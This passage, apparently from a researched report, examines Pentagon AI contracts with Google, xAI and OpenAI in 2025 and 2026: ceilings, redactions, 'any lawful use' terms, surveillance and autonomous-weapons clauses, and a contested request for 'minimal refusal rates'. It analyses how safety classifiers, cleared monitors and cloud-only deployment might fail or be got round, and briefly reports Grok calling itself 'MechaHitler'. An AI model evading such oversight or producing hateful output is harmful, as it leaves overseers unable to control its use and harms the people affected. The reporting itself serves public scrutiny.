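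Much military work involves neither weapons nor rescues. For example, software that identifies vehicles in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how an officer uses the results. Google decided to leave Maven before it published the pledge, so that decision does not show how it would have applied the wording. Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold the company to the principles, and Google warned on the same page that the list "may evolve".

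On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of "AI applications we will not pursue". Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) compared the page with earlier screenshots and found the whole passage missing. Google's explanation was a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, which did not mention the old promises. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it, Fortune (2025) reported.

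OpenAI had made the same argument at Davos a year earlier, and it has the same weakness here. It supports working with democratic governments, which Google's 2018 pledge already allowed. It could also support building weapons for them, but Hassabis and Manyika did not make that case. OpenAI had at least kept a ban on weapons when it deleted the word "military", whereas Google removed the weapons ban from its principles.

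Google signed its Pentagon agreement five months later. It is not known whether Google had this agreement in mind when it changed the principles. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) is mainly about computing: Google's AI chips, data centres and software for running AI agents across "enterprise systems". The old pledge would probably have allowed all of that, but the Pentagon's description of the same agreement also included "warfighting".

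### How xAI arrived

xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, had no comparable pledge. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from January of that year, prohibited critically harming human life, destroying property and developing weapons of mass destruction. Its examples of illegal activities included espionage and hacking. No clause dealt with military customers, conventional weapons or targeting.

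xAI's ban on destroying property, read literally, would stop an air force from using Grok to plan a bombing raid. xAI probably did not intend this, since it was soon advertising to the military, and a government contract can have its own terms. But xAI published no exceptions like those Anthropic had described in June 2024, so outsiders could not tell how the general rules applied to the Pentagon. The policy's current version, titled *SpaceXSI Acceptable Use Policy*, keeps the same clauses on harm.

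xAI (2025) announced its agreement on 14 July under the heading "Bringing frontier AI to the frontlines". It offered government customers custom models for national security, engineers with security clearances and, before long, models on classified networks. It also mentioned health care and basic science. The announcement included no military use that xAI would refuse.

Days before the xAI award, the company's chatbot, Grok, had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In September, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the xAI award "came out of nowhere", although the other companies had been under consideration for months. Musk had recently worked for the government, where he had access to sensitive contracting data. Warren asked the Pentagon whether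 officials had discussed the contract with him during that time, and who would be accountable if Grok failed.

Warren's letter gives reasons for suspicion but no evidence that Musk intervened. The procurement records list all four agreements as competed but do not show how many companies applied. The "competed" label could be valuable if the Pentagon later awards production contracts.

### The $200 million ceilings

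The Pentagon signed OpenAI's agreement on 16 June and the other three on 14 July. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase LLC. The name xAI does not appear on that page, but the CDAO named xAI as the fourth company the same day, so the AIQ Phase award must be xAI's.

Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon obligated only $1,999,998 to each company at signing, or just under $8 million of a possible $800 million in total. A ceiling lets the Pentagon add work up to that amount without negotiating a new agreement, but does not oblige it to add any, so each company was guaranteed only about $2 million. For OpenAI, which was then claiming annual recurring revenue of $10 billion, that was less than two hours of revenue.

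Federal AI contracts often have a large gap between the money obligated and the potential value, but the gap was unusually wide for these four agreements, where the Pentagon had obligated 1% of the ceilings. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* gives $7.2 billion in obligations against $91.8 billion in potential contract value, or about 8%. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted the OpenAI award with large technology contracts that guarantee only a small part of their headline value. The OpenAI award had a shorter timetable than many of those contracts, but it also guaranteed only a very small part of its headline value.

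The ceiling also affected oversight. The Pentagon must notify Congress in advance of any agreement above $500 million. Each of the four agreements was well below that threshold, but a single agreement for all $800 million would have exceeded it. There is no sign that the Pentagon divided the work to avoid notifying Congress, and it had an obvious reason to sign four agreements, since it was dealing with four companies.

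OpenAI was probably attracted mainly by the prospect of later work. A company spokesperson told DefenseScoop, in *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, that the Pentagon needed this type of contract to "scope future partnerships" and that the project could lead to a production agreement. The applications were still undecided and "could include all of our services".

The public record shows almost no later payments under the agreements. The OpenAI agreement's entry in HigherGov, a commercial database, listed a total of $1,999,999 at the end of March 2026, one dollar more than at signing (*HQ08832590012*). The Pentagon had also extended the end date by a year, to June 2027. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*) date from August 2025, so they reveal little about later payments. They list the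 original sums and two-year terms, although the official notices estimated that the work would finish in July 2026.

These figures cannot show everything the Pentagon spent on the companies' models, because entries may appear late and other military offices can sign their own agreements. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, agreed in October 2025 to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training". HigherGov lists the full sum as obligated, which is more than had been obligated under OpenAI's better-known Pentagon contract.

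Poulson also explained why such payments are hard to trace. Prototype agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. Researchers used to find them in a separate procurement database, but in 2026 the government began redirecting visitors to a replacement that requires a login. Even a careful search can miss money that reaches a developer through a cloud company or an integrator.

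### Three accounts of the same work

OpenAI (2025) announced its agreement when it introduced OpenAI for Government, a programme that gathered its existing public-sector work under one name. This work included projects with the national laboratories, NASA, the Treasury and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The programme offered government customers OpenAI's most capable models in secure environments, hands-on support and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security.

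OpenAI described the Pentagon agreement as a pilot to transform the department's "administrative operations". Its three examples were improving how service members and their families get health care, streamlining how officials look at programme and acquisition data, and supporting "proactive cyber defense". All uses had to comply with OpenAI's policies, which a company official said prohibited developing or using weapons.

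The Pentagon's notice was shorter and much broader. OpenAI would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". The notice did not define these domains, but the CDAO had listed uses for each in 2024, when it set up a unit to speed the adoption of AI. The enterprise uses included health care information, procurement and cybersecurity, and the warfighting uses included command and control, operational planning, weapons development, autonomous systems, intelligence and cyber operations.

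All three of OpenAI's examples match items on the enterprise list, so its description was accurate but omitted the other half of the agreement. A day later, its spokesperson said the contract would be used to explore where OpenAI's tools could "improve military operations", which was closer to the notice. That same day, a CDAO official told DefenseScoop that companies such as OpenAI would help build the agents needed to "increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies".

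OpenAI can fairly say that nobody had yet chosen the applications, so it named the ones it hoped to build. The programme was also not secret, since the Pentagon published its own notice the same day and a journalist could read both. But anyone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have thought the military was hiring the company to help with administrative work.

The third account, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained in September 2026 through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated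 decision-making.

The contracts match the Pentagon's notice more closely than they match OpenAI's announcement. They also cover much more than software, because the companies were to advise the military on using AI and receive information about its missions in return.

### What the companies agreed to do

The companies agreed to start by helping the Pentagon find uses for their AI. Anthropic wrote that it would work with the Pentagon to identify where frontier AI could have the most impact, then develop prototypes fine-tuned on military data. This made the companies partly responsible for choosing the applications, whereas a firm that sells a finished product can say the buyer decided how to use it.

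All four contracts provided for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would give feedback on those plans and brief officials on how their models performed and what later models might do. Google would also report on how America's adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings would be classified.

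If the Pentagon gave a company 500 old intelligence questions with answers that experienced analysts had checked, the company could measure how often its model got them right. It might find that the model confuses two kinds of missile launcher, a fault that an ordinary commercial test would not reveal, and correct this with further training.

The contracts also called for table-top exercises, in which engineers and policy experts from the companies would work through imagined situations with officials. For example, they might discuss who would notice a false report that had entered an AI system's data, and what that person would do. The companies would also give presentations and training, including several Google seminars on using AI responsibly.

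The companies were to forecast the dangers of the next generation of models. The Pentagon reasoned in the contracts that the developers were already skilled at such forecasting and knew what was coming, and so could help it "avoid strategic surprise". Anthropic said it would use its forecasts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

The most sensitive task was the prototyping. The Pentagon used identical language in all four contracts, writing that it hoped to refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Autonomous systems include armed drones, but also unarmed vehicles that carry supplies or search for mines. The wording does not show which of these the companies worked on.

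### Redactions and later additions

As the project went on, the Pentagon amended the contracts and added deliverables, the items a company must provide. The government blacked out the descriptions of these additions in the documents, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

A February 2026 amendment extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. It also allows OpenAI engineers to help military users in "warfighting support settings", including at combatant commands. The government redacted the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks, which could contain one.

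Some of the pages may also be drafts. When The Intercept asked about a clause seeking an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", OpenAI and the Pentagon said the clause came from an earlier version. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the clause was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

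This uncertainty matters most for text that appears in only one company's documents. The information-sharing terms and the three prototyping areas appear in all four companies' contracts, and Anthropic's own announcement describes very similar work, so they are unlikely to come from a misfiled draft. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles, which is a reason to scrutinize the outlet's commentary more closely than the contract language it quotes.

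### Whether the companies are too close to the military

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. Goodfriend was struck that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department to build systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". Goodfriend also thought the contracts cast doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed to place on military use, since both had agreed to work on autonomous systems.

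The documents support the view that the military and its AI suppliers work closely together, with a company helping to choose applications, receiving threat briefings and adjusting its models to military tests. People were also moving between the two sides. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, had joined a new Army Reserve unit for technology executives days before the June award, and Katrina Mulligan, who led the company's national security partnerships, was a former Pentagon official.

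The published text does not establish that the companies built systems for killing. The redacted parts may describe such work, or there may have been none when the companies signed. Work on autonomous systems also does not necessarily break a promise about autonomous weapons. A company can help a drone avoid trees and still refuse to let it choose whom to attack, but it would need to know a good deal about the finished system to be sure that its refusal was respected.

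Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected mainly to the companies' risk forecasts. Khlaaf said these had so far offered little evidence and tended to stress an AI arms race and speculative existential risks. Companies selling AI have an interest in which dangers their customers worry about, since a customer who fears falling behind in an arms race has a reason to buy more AI. Khlaaf wanted independent experts to assess the risks instead.

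Despite the conflict of interest, the Pentagon has a reason to ask developers what their next models will be able to do, because nobody outside a company can examine a model that is still in training. If a company's engineers expect the next version to be much better at breaking into networks, the Pentagon should hear this from them early. It should treat the forecast as unverified and have someone other than the developer test the model when it arrives. The published parts of the contracts do not show whether the Pentagon planned to do so.

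### Testing, and the case for buying early

Soon after the July awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done to check that the models were safe for military use. An unnamed official replied that the Pentagon would assess the models' opportunities and risks as part of the prototyping. The official mentioned "risk management practices" but declined to give details (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

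This answer seemed needlessly evasive to Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the CDAO. He thought the official should have said that the Pentagon would work with the companies on testing. Shanahan did not object to experiments, but he said the consequences would be serious if officers used the models for intelligence analysis or operational plans and a model made things up. He wanted the companies to share their test results and the government to run its own tests before officers used the models for such work.

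Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that contain what a model has learned. The government could examine and change a model much more freely with the weights than by typing in questions. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not respond.

Khlaaf argued that even experiments can cause harm. If engineers fine-tune a model on military data, users may be able to extract some of that data from its answers. A closed network reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because cleared staff are not all entitled to see the same secrets. Khlaaf also warned that errors in routine administrative work can accumulate and affect military decisions. For example, if a model miscounts spare parts, a commander could plan to use helicopters that cannot fly.

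Khlaaf said proper assessments usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for these awards. The department had also recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. However, a Pentagon task force had spent almost 18 months studying generative AI before approving its use, with safeguards, in December 2024. That study could not have covered Grok 4, which xAI was promoting as its latest model when it announced the award.

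Private companies build the best AI models, which is the basis of the Pentagon's case for buying early. Doug Matty, head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said in the office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) that commercially available products would speed the use of advanced AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The office called this a "commercial-first approach". The military would need years to build a comparable model itself, if it could build one at all, and by then the companies would have better ones.

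The small initial payments strengthen this case, because for about $8 million the Pentagon could try four suppliers and find out which models suited which tasks before spending more. Trials with real users also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. Staff who cannot get an approved tool may use an unapproved one, and Shanahan was certain that people in the Pentagon were already doing so.

All of this justifies an experiment, and Shanahan would have agreed. It is a weaker argument for operational use, where the Pentagon needs evidence that a particular model can do a particular job. In its reply to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon did not say when the experiment would end or who would decide that a model had passed.

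### First uses

By March 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the $200 million pilot to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times article. Google, OpenAI and xAI were in the same pilot, but the military was not yet using their models on classified systems. The contracts included intelligence analysis, which had been part of Anthropic's stated purpose since 2024.

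The other companies' models reached most military users through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. It began in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the platform already had 1.7 million users. A person familiar with OpenAI's work said that ChatGPT could help with document-heavy tasks in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Pentagon mentioned market research and supply chains as uses for Grok.

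These uses fit OpenAI's first description of its agreement quite well. xAI had already announced broader uses in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (December 2025), where it promised the military real-time information from Musk's social network X and a family of models for "classified operational workloads".

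## OpenAI, Google and xAI accept lawful-use terms on classified networks

When OpenAI signed its prototype agreement in June 2025, a company official said that every use had to comply with OpenAI's own policies. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sent senior Pentagon officials and commanders an AI strategy memorandum ordering the Pentagon to stop accepting such conditions (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The requirement seems to cover cloud companies and integrators as well as developers.

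### The reasoning behind "any lawful use"

Hegseth wrote little about usage policies. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models free from policies "that may limit lawful military applications", in a paragraph that also rejected diversity programmes and ideological "tuning" of models. He gave most of his reasons in the rest of the memorandum, where he described military AI as a race. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not reliably do what people intend.

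A supplier's usage policy is an obstacle for an organisation in that much of a hurry. If the Pentagon buys from several companies and replaces their models every few months, its lawyers have to check each mission against several sets of rules, any of which may have changed. Usage policies also tend to forbid some of the work the Pentagon planned. One of Hegseth's seven priority projects would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Anthropic's general policy, for example, bans both targeting and battlefield management.

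Sam Altman of OpenAI made a better argument, based on accountability, some weeks later. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as "terrified" of AI companies that act as if they had more power than the government. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not a chief executive.

This argument works well where the law settles the question, but the law leaves most questions about autonomous weapons open. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, so the main limits are policies that the Pentagon writes for itself. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), said that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, and doubted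 that contracts were well suited to doing so.

### What OpenAI's contract permits

xAI was the first of the three companies to agree to classified work. Warren's letter cites an Axios report of 23 February that the military would use Grok in classified systems. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, hours after Anthropic had turned down a similar one. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), Altman names "human responsibility for the use of force" as one of two principles that OpenAI had put into the contract.

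The next day OpenAI published three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. It also published part of the contract, so anyone can compare the limits with the clauses meant to secure them.

The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The word "lawful" already covers the first condition, the military decides its own operational requirements, and the published text does not identify the protocols. The permission is therefore very broad, and any real limit has to come from later clauses. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company accepted the Pentagon's wording on condition that the contract name the laws on surveillance and autonomy.

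OpenAI stated its limit on autonomous weapons without conditions, but the clause is conditional. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The most relevant policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may not mean the same as human control. Suppose a commander releases a swarm of armed drones over a stretch of sea for two hours and the drones then pick which ships to attack. The commander has exercised judgment, so the Pentagon could argue that the directive required no human control over the choice of each ship and that OpenAI's clause therefore did not apply. OpenAI could argue the opposite, and the published text would not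 settle the dispute. The ban on other high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, since it covers only decisions for which existing rules require a person's approval.

The contract also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. This is a sensible protection against malfunctions, but it presupposes that the military may put AI in such systems.

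OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. For weapons, the published wording only weakly supports this. The sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers simply to "Department policy". Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on X that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants and that nothing in the released language makes it follow the current one in perpetuity. He thought OpenAI's claim was stronger for surveillance, where the contract did seem to bind the Pentagon to existing law. A change of policy is plausible, since Hegseth told the CDAO in his memorandum to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it.

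An unpublished clause might answer Bullock. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from releasing the whole contract, because the contract concerns a classified system.

### The surveillance wording of 2 March

The original agreement's surveillance clause required the Pentagon to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment and the main intelligence laws, and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. But data brokers openly sell phone location records and fitness app data, and it was doubtful whether these counted as private information. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that experts have long warned that AI can assemble such scattered data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

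When a user on X asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercial data at scale under the contract, OpenAI's Mulligan initially replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that this was false. A declassified 2022 government report describes purchases of commercial data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant. Mulligan also conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying datasets.

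On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording for its Pentagon agreement. Altman told staff in a memo that the company should not have rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Under the new text, the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. Axios reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three of the company's limits.

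The revision directly addressed data brokers, and Bullock called it a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. The remaining objection is to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". When an intelligence agency collects foreigners' messages, it also collects many messages from Americans who write to them. The government calls this incidental collection and considers it lawful. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the new wording would let the department do much as it liked and then say it had not meant to.

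Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider a model's compiling of dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases to be "surveillance". Carson is not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the published clauses do not define the term.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. If the contract contains this limit, it may be the firmest one there, because it depends on who is using the model rather than on what the user intends. Carson did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep the model out of much urgent intelligence work during the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security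 Division, said a real restriction on the NSA would appear in the contract, and that OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the text.

### Whether OpenAI can enforce its limits

OpenAI's best reply is that its critics put too much weight on contract language. Mulligan said usage policies on their own are "not a guarantee of anything". Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said technology companies would always depend somewhat on how the Pentagon interpreted a contract, and thought Anthropic had expected too much from its own contract. Anthropic's experience supports them, because a court described its restrictions as purely contractual and the company could not see the military's prompts. OpenAI also relies on cloud-only deployment, safety controls that it runs itself, and security-cleared staff.

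Under cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's model runs in a data centre, not on the weapon. It therefore cannot guide a drone that has lost its radio link, which is a real restriction for a swarm flying through heavy jamming. The restriction is much weaker where the link works. A model in a data centre could choose a building from satellite images and send the coordinates to a missile battery, and the missile would need no language model on board. OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment" is true of weapons that have to make decisions while cut off, but in other designs a model in the cloud could make the decision.

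Kahn explains that the safety controls include classifiers that check each prompt and block those that appear to break a limit, and that OpenAI may also train its models to resist such requests. These controls could catch an explicit request to monitor a list of American protesters, but many requests would be harder to judge. For example, an analyst might paste in 400 device numbers with their locations and ask which devices were at the same address at the same time. The surveillance limit depends on whether the owners are Americans and where the data came from, and the prompt might not reveal either.

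A classifier might also block a lawful use. OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over its safety controls, and that the Pentagon agreed to this. Yet Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. Both statements can be true, because Hegseth can decide what to request while OpenAI's software blocks some requests. But Hegseth had just ordered the removal of suppliers' limits on lawful use, and he would probably not tolerate many blocked requests. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the added restrictions "window dressing" on a contract for all lawful purposes.

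Cleared staff could notice patterns that a classifier misses, if they are allowed to look. They would be watching a department with over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. The engineers OpenAI embeds with military users have a support role. OpenAI says cleared safety researchers will also be involved, and the redacted "System Oversight" section may describe their powers.

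In February OpenAI told the public that it could "independently verify" that nobody crossed its limits, but it has since described its role more modestly. In July it wrote of sensitive settings where its visibility "may appropriately be limited". OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, promises public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and tools to help them trace how AI affected a decision. The company added that it does not oversee the government and should not, which is a reasonable position for a private company.

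Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter backing Anthropic's refusal, and Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think the deal was worth it. Some staff and outside analysts proposed that independent lawyers read the full contract and report to concerned employees. Lawyers with security clearances might have been able to answer much of the criticism this way without publishing anything. In defence, Altman said OpenAI had moved fast to calm a conflict that could have damaged the whole industry. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

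### The document asking for "minimal refusal rates"

Pentagon documents that The Intercept obtained in September 2026 raised a further doubt about OpenAI's safety controls. An updated version of the 2025 agreement, labelled P00003, lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate document, dated 6 February, agreeing to the contents of P00003.

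OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had apparently proposed the phrase in a draft and that OpenAI had rejected it before signing. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was final, then retracted that. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, then suggested that it might be a draft but was unsure. Tiedeman promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but did not say when. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

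No corrected version has been published since. The agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. OpenAI's account is plausible, because negotiators often exchange several drafts under one number, and the signatures of 6 February may apply to a later draft. The denial would be easier to accept if the Pentagon produced that draft. The Pentagon's own statement covers only active contracts, so it would still be true if a contract no longer in force had contained the phrase.

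Even as a draft, the document shows what the Pentagon wanted. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took "minimal refusal" to mean few safeguards or none. The phrase could also have a milder meaning, since ordinary models refuse many legitimate military questions, and Anthropic and Scale AI had both adapted models to refuse less. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, it declined. An army may lawfully rank targets, so a model that refused such requests would often be useless for something the contract allows. OpenAI has said it will not remove "key technical safeguards" for national security work, but it has not published a list of what its military models refuse.

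### Google, xAI and the agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The German broadcaster DW listed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia, SpaceX and a startup called Reflection. SpaceX was included because it had merged with xAI. Oracle soon became the eighth company.

The Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and said the purpose was to combine data, improve awareness and help fighters make decisions. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but this is only an inference. The Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) reports that one of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.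 That requirement may be similar to OpenAI's clause or stronger.

No text of Google's or xAI's agreements has been published, and neither company is known to have obtained clauses like OpenAI's on surveillance and weapons, or control over its own classifiers. It is also unclear what some of the companies are supplying. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that Nvidia, best known for its chips, also makes development tools and open models, and could be providing any of them.

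The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on one supplier, and buying from eight companies helps it do that. It had good reason to worry about this after its break with Anthropic. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, written after OpenAI and xAI had signed, the commentator thezvi wrote that Claude was still the only model of its kind running on classified networks. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's position, because the Pentagon can replace a company that insists on a restriction. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

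Warren wrote to Hegseth on 6 July and asked for answers by 20 July. She requested the full text of all eight agreements and an explanation of any differences between them, including whether the Pentagon had offered the other companies terms that it denied Anthropic. She asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February and how xAI's February deal compared with the terms announced in May. She also asked whether the military uses AI at any stage of choosing targets, how it checks the results, and whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. Another question concerned Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model when the Pentagon chose it.

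### GenAI.mil

The classified agreements remain mostly secret, but the Pentagon has publicized GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform. Hegseth's memorandum made the platform another of the seven priority projects, to give AI models to all three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". When it launched with Gemini, officials said other models would soon follow, but ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to arrive, much longer than Hegseth's 30 days.

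The Pentagon said that by 1 May over 1.3 million people had used the platform, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. Warren objected that the only evidence of success the Pentagon offered was the amount of use. Use also appears to have been fairly light, since even 90 million prompts would average about 70 per user over five months, or fewer than one per working day.

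The named tasks are administrative. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists summarising policy documents, drafting contract materials, and producing internal reports and compliance checklists, along with broader "planning" and "mission support". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) adds filling out travel forms. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all approved for sensitive unclassified data, at Impact Level 5.

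OpenAI's terms for GenAI.mil permit more than the listed uses. The company describes the safeguards on its models there as "supporting all lawful uses", the same standard as on the classified networks. A logistics officer might use ChatGPT only for fuel orders, but the published terms would also let a planner use it to prepare an attack, provided the documents were unclassified.

### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

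On 8 July, the day Hegseth's 180 days ran out, OpenAI published a general statement of what it will and won't do for governments, though nothing on record connects the two. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the principles apply to its existing Pentagon work and that the February restrictions are consistent with them. David Kris, a national security expert, helped run the process, which included listening sessions with staff.

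In its principles, OpenAI declines to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not exclude intelligence operations or "offensive and defensive military operations". OpenAI argues that the same operation can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context, so the distinction is a poor boundary. This is a fair point, and OpenAI employees had made much the same one about the Anduril partnership.

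The company also writes that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", but that systems that automate substantial parts of the process need "heightened scrutiny". Reviewers are to consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it.

OpenAI's July principles differ most from its February terms in their wording on weapons. In February, OpenAI promised "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Now it refuses systems that identify, select and engage targets by themselves without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It says appropriate judgment does not require a human decision on every action, but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. In the earlier drone example, the commander had fixed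 the area and the time. If she had also limited the targets to one class of warship, the July principles could allow an OpenAI model to direct the attack, while the February limit, as announced, would forbid it.

OpenAI can still call the two consistent, because a company may accept a stricter rule in one contract than it applies to its business in general. But the February contract was already looser than the announcement, and the July wording is close to the Pentagon's directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

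In other respects the principles are stricter than the contract. They apply whether or not the law requires human control. OpenAI also insists that human judgment be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and recognises that people may defer to a system's answers or lack the time to check them. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour on a model's recommendation would probably not meet this standard, but would satisfy a rule that only requires a human signature.

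OpenAI alone decides how to apply the principles. It likens its future decisions to "case law" that will make the principles clearer over time. Courts publish their case law, but OpenAI has promised to share these precedents only within the company, as far as security rules allow.

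## Anthropic's two exclusions, the break with the Pentagon, and Claude's reported use in combat

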